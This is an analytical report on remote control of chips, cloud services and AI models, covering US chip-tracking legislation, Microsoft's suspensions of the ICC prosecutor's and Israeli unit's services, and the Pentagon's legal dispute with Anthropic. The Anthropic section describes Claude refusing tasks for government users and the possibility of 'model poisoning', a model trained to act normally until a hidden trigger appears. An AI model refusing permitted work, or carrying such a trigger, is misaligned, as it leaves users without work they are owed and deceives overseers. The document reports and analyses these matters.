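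A smuggler has two better options than faking the delay. One is to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a small device near the server, which would respond while the chip ran somewhere else. How difficult this is depends on how well the chip protects its key. The easier option is to keep the chip off the network so that it never responds. Officials can then see which of a buyer's chips have stopped responding, but not where they went. They can send an inspector or refuse the buyer's next shipment, while the missing chips keep running.

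A location check alone does not shut down a chip, unlike the "operating license" proposed by the Center for a New American Security, under which a chip without valid authorisation stops working. The two designs can use much of the same machinery, since both need a secret key in the chip and a trusted server. An engineer could turn a location check into an operating license by making the chip shut down whenever it failed the check. This is a fair reason to worry about what might follow a tracking law, but the engineer would have to add the shutdown function deliberately.

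### China's summons and Nvidia's statement

At the end of July 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator alleged "serious security issues" and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025).

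Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., a former US government cybersecurity official, replied within days. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* noted that the company published the reply in both English and Chinese, and MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) described it as an attempt to reassure regulators and the public. Nvidia was protecting its Chinese market as well as opposing American proposals. A Chinese company that thought Washington could find or disable Nvidia's chips would have a strong reason to buy Chinese ones. This gave Nvidia a motive to resist even a harmless tracking feature, though it does not make the company's engineering argument wrong.

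Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that its GPUs, the chips it sells for AI, contain any of the three. A backdoor is a hidden way around a system's normal protections. Nvidia's main argument is that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure. Good security uses several layers so that no one flaw can bring down a system, but with a built-in switch, an attacker needs only to take control of the switch. Nvidia called such switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

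A strong argument against remote disabling is that attackers could use it too. If chips obeyed a stop command signed with a government key, anyone who stole the key, or found a flaw in the code that checks the signature, could stop all of them, whoever owned them. Designers could reduce the danger by requiring signatures from two independent bodies. A chip that needs regular permission to run has a different weakness, because an attacker only has to block the permission, not forge it. If the chip needed a signal every minute, a short network failure could stop a data centre. Permission that lasted a month would prevent that, but would also let a stolen chip run for up to a month.

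Nvidia weakened its case somewhat by exaggerating what was at risk. It listed hospital scanners, air-traffic radar, casino machines and game consoles among the products that use its GPUs. But the Chip Security Act covered only chips and computers in certain export-control categories, and most of the products Nvidia named probably use less powerful chips.

The company's historical example was the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency promoted in 1993. Approved bodies were to hold copies of its encryption keys for the government, an arrangement called key escrow. Nvidia pointed out that researchers found fundamental flaws and that the government's access undermined users' confidence. The best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while evading the government's access. The episode therefore also suggests that the people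 under surveillance may defeat chip controls that still burden honest users.

Nvidia also compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides "you shouldn't be driving". This argument defends the customer's control over the chip, so it would apply equally to a switch that Nvidia held.

The statement barely discussed location. It mentioned "find my phone" only to argue that such phone features differ from a GPU kill switch because users choose and control them. Some of its arguments apply to location checks better than others.

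| Nvidia's argument | Against remote disabling | Against location checks |
|---|---|---|
| One weakness could bring down many systems | Strong, since a stolen key or a flaw could stop every chip with the switch | Weak, since a false request produces only a signed reply, though new code can always contain flaws |
| The Clipper Chip failed | Relevant, since officials or a company would hold a powerful secret | Limited, since the server needs only public keys, but evasion is a real problem |
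| The dealer should not control the brake | Applies fully | Does not apply, since the owner can still use the chip |
| Users should know and consent | Applies to a hidden or compulsory switch | Applies to a compulsory check, even one that users know about |
| Customers will lose trust in American technology | Applies | Also applies, since the Chinese regulator objected to tracking as well |

### Replies from security specialists and sponsors

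Some critics attacked location checks directly. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that building location verification into chips would create weaknesses that could compromise the systems those chips power, including those of American allies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that ping-based checks use security features already in advanced chips, and that working prototypes run on Nvidia chips. It adds that chips already transmit large amounts of data about their temperature and power use.

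The reply is persuasive about feasibility but does not fully answer the security objection. Any code that responds to outside messages could contain a mistake, and an attacker might exploit that mistake to reach something more important than the chip's location. The risk depends on whether designers keep the location code separate from the chip's other functions. The March 2026 text also gave Commerce the option of having inspectors count the chips in a building, which avoids the objection because it adds no code to the chips.

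A ping does not reveal what a chip is computing, and the Action Fund maintains that the method does not enable government surveillance. But the 2025 bill let the Commerce Department compile a register of where advanced chips were and who used them. It required the department to prioritise confidentiality only when adding the second-stage mechanisms. A foreign cloud company might reasonably want to know who could read that register.

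The chip industry also questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster has an interest in the bill's success, so his word alone would not prove that Nvidia thought tracking was feasible, but by then the company had its own tracking product.

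### Nvidia's own tracking software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. It is free and open source, and it uses cryptography to check that a GPU is genuine and unaltered (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. They will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia did not explain in the announcement how the tool determines location.

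This goes further than Nvidia's 2025 statement, which defended "optional software features, controlled by the user", because the feature is no longer optional for these customers. Nvidia did not announce any way to stop a chip from working, so its position on disabling seems unchanged. Its contract terms are also narrower than the legal duty the House committee wanted, because Nvidia decides which customers they cover. It did not name American neoclouds or foreign companies that run chips for their own use. The tool covered just over 100,000 GPUs at the time, about as many as a few large data centres hold.

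The politics had changed considerably by then. Bloomberg described the new policy as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia announced the policy just before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Congress about chips reaching China. Nvidia probably also had less commercial reason to oppose controls. It had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the previous quarter, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

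At least one seller's reaction supports Cotton's argument that tracking can help exports. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that new US licensing rules had added a layer of compliance for honest customers, though it was too early to tell whether business would slow. He said the company would promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that would help to get approval.

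### The defence bill of December 2026

Supporters of the Chip Security Act attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By July 2026 they were trying to add it along with two other measures, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of the measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

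*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the measures gained momentum in the autumn after revelations that Huang had had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse the executive of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation, and Huang told Congress he had not shared sensitive information. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said at the hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier export bill and now claimed to support restrictions.

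Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, cleared all three measures for the defence bill the same day. By then, according to Faisal, the Chip Security Act would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" of advanced chips shipped abroad. House leaders released the defence bill's full text of more than 4,000 pages on December 8, and Shepardson and Freifeld report that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The requirements were not yet law, but the House could vote as soon as that week. If negotiators kept the one-year deadline from the March text, the Commerce Department would have until about the end of 2027 to choose between checking chips by signal and sending people to count them.

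## Microsoft and orders to suspend cloud services

A cloud provider can remotely cut off a customer in another country by closing the customer's account. A government that can give the provider orders therefore has some power over people it does not govern. In Europe, that government is usually the United States, because the American companies Microsoft, Amazon and Google control more than 70 percent of the cloud market, according to *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Propp, 2026).

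The provider may then owe contradictory duties to two governments. Suppose Borel, the hypothetical cloud firm, is American and hosts a Dutch ministry's files in Amsterdam. If the US government orders Borel to cut the ministry off, Borel must break either American law or its Dutch contract. It will probably obey the government that can imprison its executives. The European Union has a blocking statute to counteract foreign sanctions. It activated the statute in 2018 against US sanctions on Iran, but Propp judges that the statute has not worked especially well.

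### The commitments of April 2025

At the end of April 2025, during a tariff dispute between the US and the EU, Microsoft announced five "digital commitments" to Europe. In one, it promised to "promptly and vigorously contest" by every legal means, including in court, any government's order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe, which it called an "unlikely event". It also promised to write this commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, binding the American parent company as well as its subsidiaries.

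Microsoft also made plans in case it lost in court. It would name European partners to keep services running, store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and give the partners the legal right to use them. It was already making such arrangements with Bleu, a French venture of Capgemini and Orange that runs Microsoft software under French control, and with Delos, a German counterpart owned by SAP. A board made up only of European nationals would oversee the European data centres.

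The company added that its data centres "aren't on wheels". Hugh Milward, its vice-president of corporate affairs in the UK, used the same phrase in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), when a British MP asked whether the country should worry about its dependence on Microsoft. The MP replied that he was less worried about the investments than about how safe the UK was with American companies so deeply involved in its defence and government systems. A data centre in Britain will stay there whatever happens in Washington, but its location does not determine who can close an account on it.

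### What a promise to sue can guarantee

The promise gives a European government a contractual claim against Microsoft if the company complies with a suspension order without contesting it. A lawsuit by Microsoft would also force American officials to show which statute authorised the order. Microsoft has sued the executive branch before, four times during the Obama administration.

But Microsoft could contest an order while obeying it, as the steel companies did when they sued President Truman in 1952. Unless a judge suspended the order, a ministry's services could be off for as long as the case lasted, and Microsoft might then lose. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that analyses the company, pointed out that the promise also depends on the US government obeying its own courts, and that the announcement did not address what would happen if the government refused.

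The clause also has gaps. An order to stop serving one person is arguably not an order to suspend "cloud operations in Europe". Microsoft offered the clause only to national governments and the Commission, so hospitals and private companies do not get it. The clause also does not cover Microsoft's own decisions.

The Swiss copies are the more useful protection in a long dispute, because the partners would already have the right to use them when an order arrived. The partners would still need machines and people able to run a very large system. They would also need security updates, because cloud software soon becomes dangerous to use without them. The announcement did not explain how the partners would get these updates once Microsoft had to stop helping them.

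### The prosecutor's email account

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. It issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over alleged war crimes in Gaza. On February 6, 2025, President Trump responded with an executive order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act that imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan.

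The order bars Americans and American companies from giving a sanctioned person financial, material or technological support, so Microsoft needed no separate instruction about Khan. Violators risk up to twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*.

In May, the Associated Press article *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft did not respond to Quell's request for comment. Two weeks later, it told Danish media, "At no point did Microsoft cease or suspend its services to the ICC" (Microsoft, 2025). In the same statement, it acknowledged that it had been in touch with the court since February during "the process that resulted in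 the disconnection of its sanctioned official".

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. The court kept its service, and one of its officials lost his. What remains unclear is who disconnected him, and Microsoft has described this in several ways:

- In early June 2025, its president, Brad Smith, repeated that the company had not stopped serving the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.
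- Later that month, Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported that Microsoft had suspended the account, and that the company described the decision as one made in consultation with the court.
- In February 2026, Microsoft told British MPs that the response to the sanctions had been the court's and not its own. It then apologised for an inaccuracy and asked them to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. It still maintained that the court made the decisions about its users' access.

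At most, this evidence supports the conclusion that Khan lost his account because of the US sanctions, after talks between Microsoft and the court. The British government's response was more favourable to Microsoft. Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025) records that ministers, asked in Parliament about the suspension, declined to comment and answered in July 2025 that Microsoft had "strongly denied this action". But Microsoft's public denials were about service to the court, not to Khan.

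The April commitments would probably not have helped Khan. The sanctions named a person and did not order Microsoft to suspend its European operations, and the court is neither a national government nor the Commission. Microsoft has mentioned discussions with the court but not a lawsuit on his behalf.

### What the court did next

The United States sanctioned ten more judges and prosecutors during 2025 and considered sanctioning the whole court. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, told JusticeInfo that the individual sanctions had slowed the prosecutors' work but had not stopped investigations, whereas sanctions on the institution would "bring things to a halt". A company unsure what counts as "providing services" under the existing sanctions may also cut off more than the law requires. The Dutch government, as the court's host, has been talking to suppliers to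 prevent this.

Court staff backed up evidence in case Microsoft had to stop serving the court. On October 31, 2025, the court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state. The court's evidence systems are harder to replace than its office software. Prosecutors review evidence in RelativityOne, a cloud service from a Chicago company under a five-year contract signed in 2022. They store it in eVault, from a company in Boston. Microsoft helped build the wider evidence system. In October 2025, a Microsoft spokesperson said that nothing prevented the company from continuing to serve the court.

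Even a complete change of software would not solve all of the officials' problems. Propp notes that the sanctions cut them off from Visa, Mastercard, Amazon and Airbnb, and Khan's British bank accounts were blocked.

### The CLOUD Act and the French Senate

A government may want a customer's data without wanting to stop the service. The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018, lets American authorities use legal process such as a warrant to obtain data from a company under US jurisdiction, even if the company stores it abroad. The law followed a long court case in which Microsoft resisted a warrant for emails stored in Ireland.

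Microsoft now says the 2018 Act guarantees its right to object when an American demand conflicts with EU law. That is a generous description, because the Act's special procedure for such objections protects only the laws of countries that have a data-access agreement with the United States. The EU has none, and Propp reports that negotiations have stalled under the second Trump administration. A company can still ask a judge to weigh the conflict under older legal principles, but the outcome is uncertain.

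On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. Senators asked whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's explicit agreement. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he could not. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* reports that Microsoft's representatives told the senators the company would hand over data if compelled.

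Carniaux's answer described the position of every company subject to US law, including some European ones, and was not evidence that American officials had taken any French data. OVHcloud, a French provider, has publicly acknowledged that it complies with the CLOUD Act, and Canadian prosecutors have ordered it to supply data for a criminal case.

Encryption can protect a customer's data from disclosure better than a contract can. If only the customer holds the key, any files Microsoft is forced to hand over will be unreadable. Microsoft offers this option, along with "confidential" computing designed to keep data hidden from the company even during processing. Neither helps against a suspension, because a customer that loses access to its files cannot open them even if it holds the key.

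### The Israeli military unit

In May 2025, Microsoft announced that an internal review, with help from an outside firm, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). In August, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store and process huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft then opened a second review.

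On September 25, Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, although no government had ordered it to. Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that the company's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. "Microsoft is not a government or a country," he wrote, adding that like every company it decides what to offer its customers. Microsoft was clearly asserting corporate control over its services against a state.

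Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from looking at what the unit had stored, so investigators searched the company's own accounts, contracts and messages. They found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. A provider that does not read customers' files will often learn of a violation only through a leak. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain.

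The delay also gave the unit time to leave Microsoft's cloud. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the unit appears to have moved the intercepted calls out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's report, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon. Microsoft's withdrawal of service therefore may not have stopped the surveillance. The company's cybersecurity work for Israel continued. In a letter described in Human Rights Watch's *Palestine Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025), human rights groups called on Microsoft to go further and suspend all business that contributed to abuses by Israeli government bodies.

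### Who answered for each decision

| Decision | Who made it | Procedure | Main route for a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on Khan | President Trump | Published executive order, with no prior hearing | US courts, or Congress |
| Loss of Khan's account | Disputed between Microsoft and the court | Private talks | The court's contract with Microsoft |
| Loss of service to the Israeli unit | Microsoft | Internal review under its terms of service | The ministry's contract with Microsoft |

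The sanctions were harsh, but their opponents knew who had made the decision and could read the order. Accountability is weakest in the case of Khan's account. Microsoft refused to give details, citing customer confidentiality, and the court has said little, so each can leave the responsibility with the other.

Smith put his name to the decision to cut Israeli access to Microsoft products and explained it to staff. But Microsoft had written the rule, investigated the breach and chosen the penalty itself, with no independent body to review the result. Most of the pressure came from outside the company. Protests over Microsoft's work with Israel had led to the firing or arrest of a dozen employees, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance*.

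### European policy at the end of 2026

On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed a law to reduce dependence on foreign providers. Its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) puts EU providers' share of their home market at 15 percent, down from 29 percent in 2017. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said, "We want to be sure nobody has a kill switch," according to TechRepublic's *EU Unveils 'Sovereignty Package' to Break Reliance on US, Chinese Tech*. Nine days after the proposal, two Anthropic models went offline worldwide because of a US export order, which added urgency to the plan.

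The law would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels. The percentages are the Commission's estimates, as Propp reports them.

| Level | Main requirement | Share of public contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An EU entity, which may be an American company's subsidiary, keeps the data in the EU | About 70% |
| 2 | No foreign state can reach the data or cut off the service | About 20% |
| 3 | No foreign control of the provider | Under 10% |
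| 4 | No foreign control of its components and products either | About 1% |

At level 2, a provider must also guarantee that nobody can compel it to comply with foreign sanctions, according to the law firm Freshfields. Microsoft's promise to sue does not meet this requirement, because Microsoft could lose in court. Freshfields describes the requirement as ruling out disruption by any "foreign actor". Read literally, that would include Microsoft's American headquarters, which could no longer cut off a European public body as it cut off the Israeli unit.

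Most contracts, though, would need only level 1, which would carry no guarantee against a shutdown. The Commission could admit providers from friendly countries to level 3, but only if those countries have no power to compel a provider to disrupt service or enforce sanctions that European law does not recognise. The United States has such powers. A public body could still buy a service below its required level if it found no adequate alternative or if compliance cost too much, and Propp thinks this exception could let the large American providers back in.

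American and European companies have attacked the proposal for opposite reasons. CCIA's *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) gives the technology industry's main objection in its title. European cloud providers complain in CISPE's *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* that levels 1 and 2 "cannot be called Sovereign" and that officials would not even have to check whether a European service exists. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Irion and Zuzanna Warso likewise expect the law to preserve the status quo. The estimated shares support the European critics more than the American ones, since American subsidiaries already meet most of the requirements for level 1.

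Members of the European Parliament pressed in November for more European control over essential technologies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The Cloud and AI Development Act was still a proposal on November 18, when the Parliament's researchers updated their briefing, *Cloud and AI development act* (European Parliament, 2026). It would give governments a year after it takes effect to assess their risks and up to another year to change providers. Even if the law took effect in mid-2027, in 2029 a ministry could still be using a service that Washington can suspend.

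## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over who controls a deployed model

Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026, officials complained that the company might disable or alter Claude on its own initiative in the middle of an operation, and they designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. In August a federal judge in California ruled one designation unlawful, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other.

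### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin described what followed, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. That July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. It also granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

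Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms of use than it gave its commercial customers. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. But the terms always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which Claude might identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the weapon.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes new kinds of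 surveillance possible that existing law does not address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

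Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was dangerous and the other that it was essential. A supplier can be both, and a department that depends on a company it distrusts has some reason to want control over it. But the Defense Production Act would have been an odd remedy for suspected sabotage, because Anthropic would still have trained the models.

Amodei announced on February 26 that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. Just over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to make the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could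 conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He added that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months.

Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor at a difficult time for Anthropic, and Lin's order does not include OpenAI's terms. The agreement confirms that the Pentagon had another supplier available. Some OpenAI and Google employees later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

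### One decision under two statutes

Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, and Anthropic received them the next day. The two statutes overlap, but their wording differs in ways that later mattered in court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
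| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Advance notice to the company | The statute does not require it | Required, with 30 days to reply, unless an urgent national-security interest justifies a delay |
| Where the company can sue | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

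Under either statute, the secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

Section 3252 covers sensitive national-security systems. Hegseth took every action that Section 4713 allows against all of Anthropic's products, so the company could not supply the department and contractors could not use Claude in their work for the department. Within days, the department's chief information officer gave officials 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and ordered them to write the ban into all current and future contracts.

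Civilian agencies had already started to comply with Trump's order. The Office of Personnel Management and the Treasury both blocked Claude. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures stayed in place, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. Lin temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a war. As a result, MeriTalk reported, contractors still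 could not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

Michael made the government's case in a four-page memo dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He argued that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or back doors. He also warned that the model could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

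Two Anthropic executives answered in sworn declarations that focused on how the Pentagon runs Claude. Anthropic controls the service that ordinary customers use, so it could take two models offline after the Commerce Department's export order in June. For military use, Anthropic supplies a model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and the recipient runs it in an environment that Anthropic cannot enter.

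In the hypothetical case, the developer, Alder, would give a copy of Wren to the cloud company, Castor, which would run it for the army on a closed network. Alder could then withdraw Wren from every other customer without affecting the army's copy. The arrangement would therefore protect the army from Alder, but Castor could still turn off the machines.

Anthropic's executives swore that the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model, and could not see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. A deployed model also stays the same until someone replaces it.

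The government offered no evidence to the contrary, and its position changed within a week. On March 17, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, on March 24, he dropped that claim and discussed only the danger from new versions of the model. The government's lawyers eventually told Lin that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

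This is strong evidence that Anthropic had no remote switch. It comes from an interested party, but the government had strong reason to rebut it and could have inspected its own systems to do so. The government had begun auditing the Anthropic technology it was using, and did not claim to have found anything malicious.

Anthropic could still influence Claude before delivery and by deciding what to deliver next.

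| Action | Who can take it |
|---|---|
| Turn off a deployed model | The Pentagon or the contractor running it |
| Train a model to refuse certain tasks | Anthropic, before delivery |
| Produce a newer model | Anthropic |
| Install the newer model | The Pentagon, after testing |
| Enforce the two exclusions | Anthropic, but only through its contract |

Updating Claude, unlike updating an ordinary program, requires Anthropic to train a complete replacement. Cloud providers and the department then test the new model before anyone uses it in operations. If Anthropic stopped supplying new models, the installed one would keep working but would gradually fall behind. Anthropic's remaining power therefore acts slowly rather than at once, though it could matter a good deal in a field where models improve every few months.

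A more plausible danger is that Anthropic could plant something harmful in a new model before delivering it. Developers can in principle train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase or situation appears, and testers might never try that trigger. The government called this "model poisoning". But any AI developer could do it, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" models. The case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether the department could trust the company.

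### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. To win on this point, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response.

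Much of the evidence of motive had come from officials' own statements. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not accept this. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while the department praised the company and gave it security clearances. The record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that officials were willing to make a deal privately after publicly punishing Anthropic.

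One of Lin's inferences is less convincing. The government's lawyers had said that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of its contract terms, and Lin took this as an admission that the company could not have avoided punishment by signing. But Hegseth's ultimatum had offered to spare Anthropic if it signed. That offer weakens the government's case more than Lin's, because a signed contract would not stop a company intent on sabotage.

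Lin's order rests on several other grounds as well:

- Anthropic had a right to know the allegations and respond before the government branded it a security risk. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. Had officials asked Anthropic first, it could have corrected their mistake about remote access.
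- Section 3252 is aimed at hostile actors who subvert systems covertly. A company that openly insists on contract terms does not become an "adversary" by doing so.
- Hegseth asserted that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them.
- The department's own rules called for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary. It came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.
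- Hegseth had no legal authority to forbid contractors from all business with Anthropic. The government admitted this but had never withdrawn the order.

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The company invoked *Youngstown*, the steel-mill case, but Lin found that a few passing references to procurement statutes did not show that a president lacks authority to tell agencies to stop using a product. She still blocked the agencies from carrying out the order because she found it retaliatory.

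Lin left the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing powers intact. It could lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from whomever it liked, but it could not use "the empty invocation of national security" to punish a critic. At the hearing, Lin had asked the government's lawyer whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

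### The D.C. Circuit's decision

At the argument in May, two of the three appeals judges seemed sympathetic to the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The Pentagon reconsidered its designation and reaffirmed it on June 3, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026). Anthropic challenged that decision too, and the court combined the cases.

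On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk covered by § 4713. He relied on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude rather than on a remote switch, noting that they had stopped it from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". He also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, which left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed.

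Lin had considered similar evidence and found it weak. The refusals she described happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation while talking to a software supplier, but the company took no action to stop it, and Amodei told the department that he had no objection.

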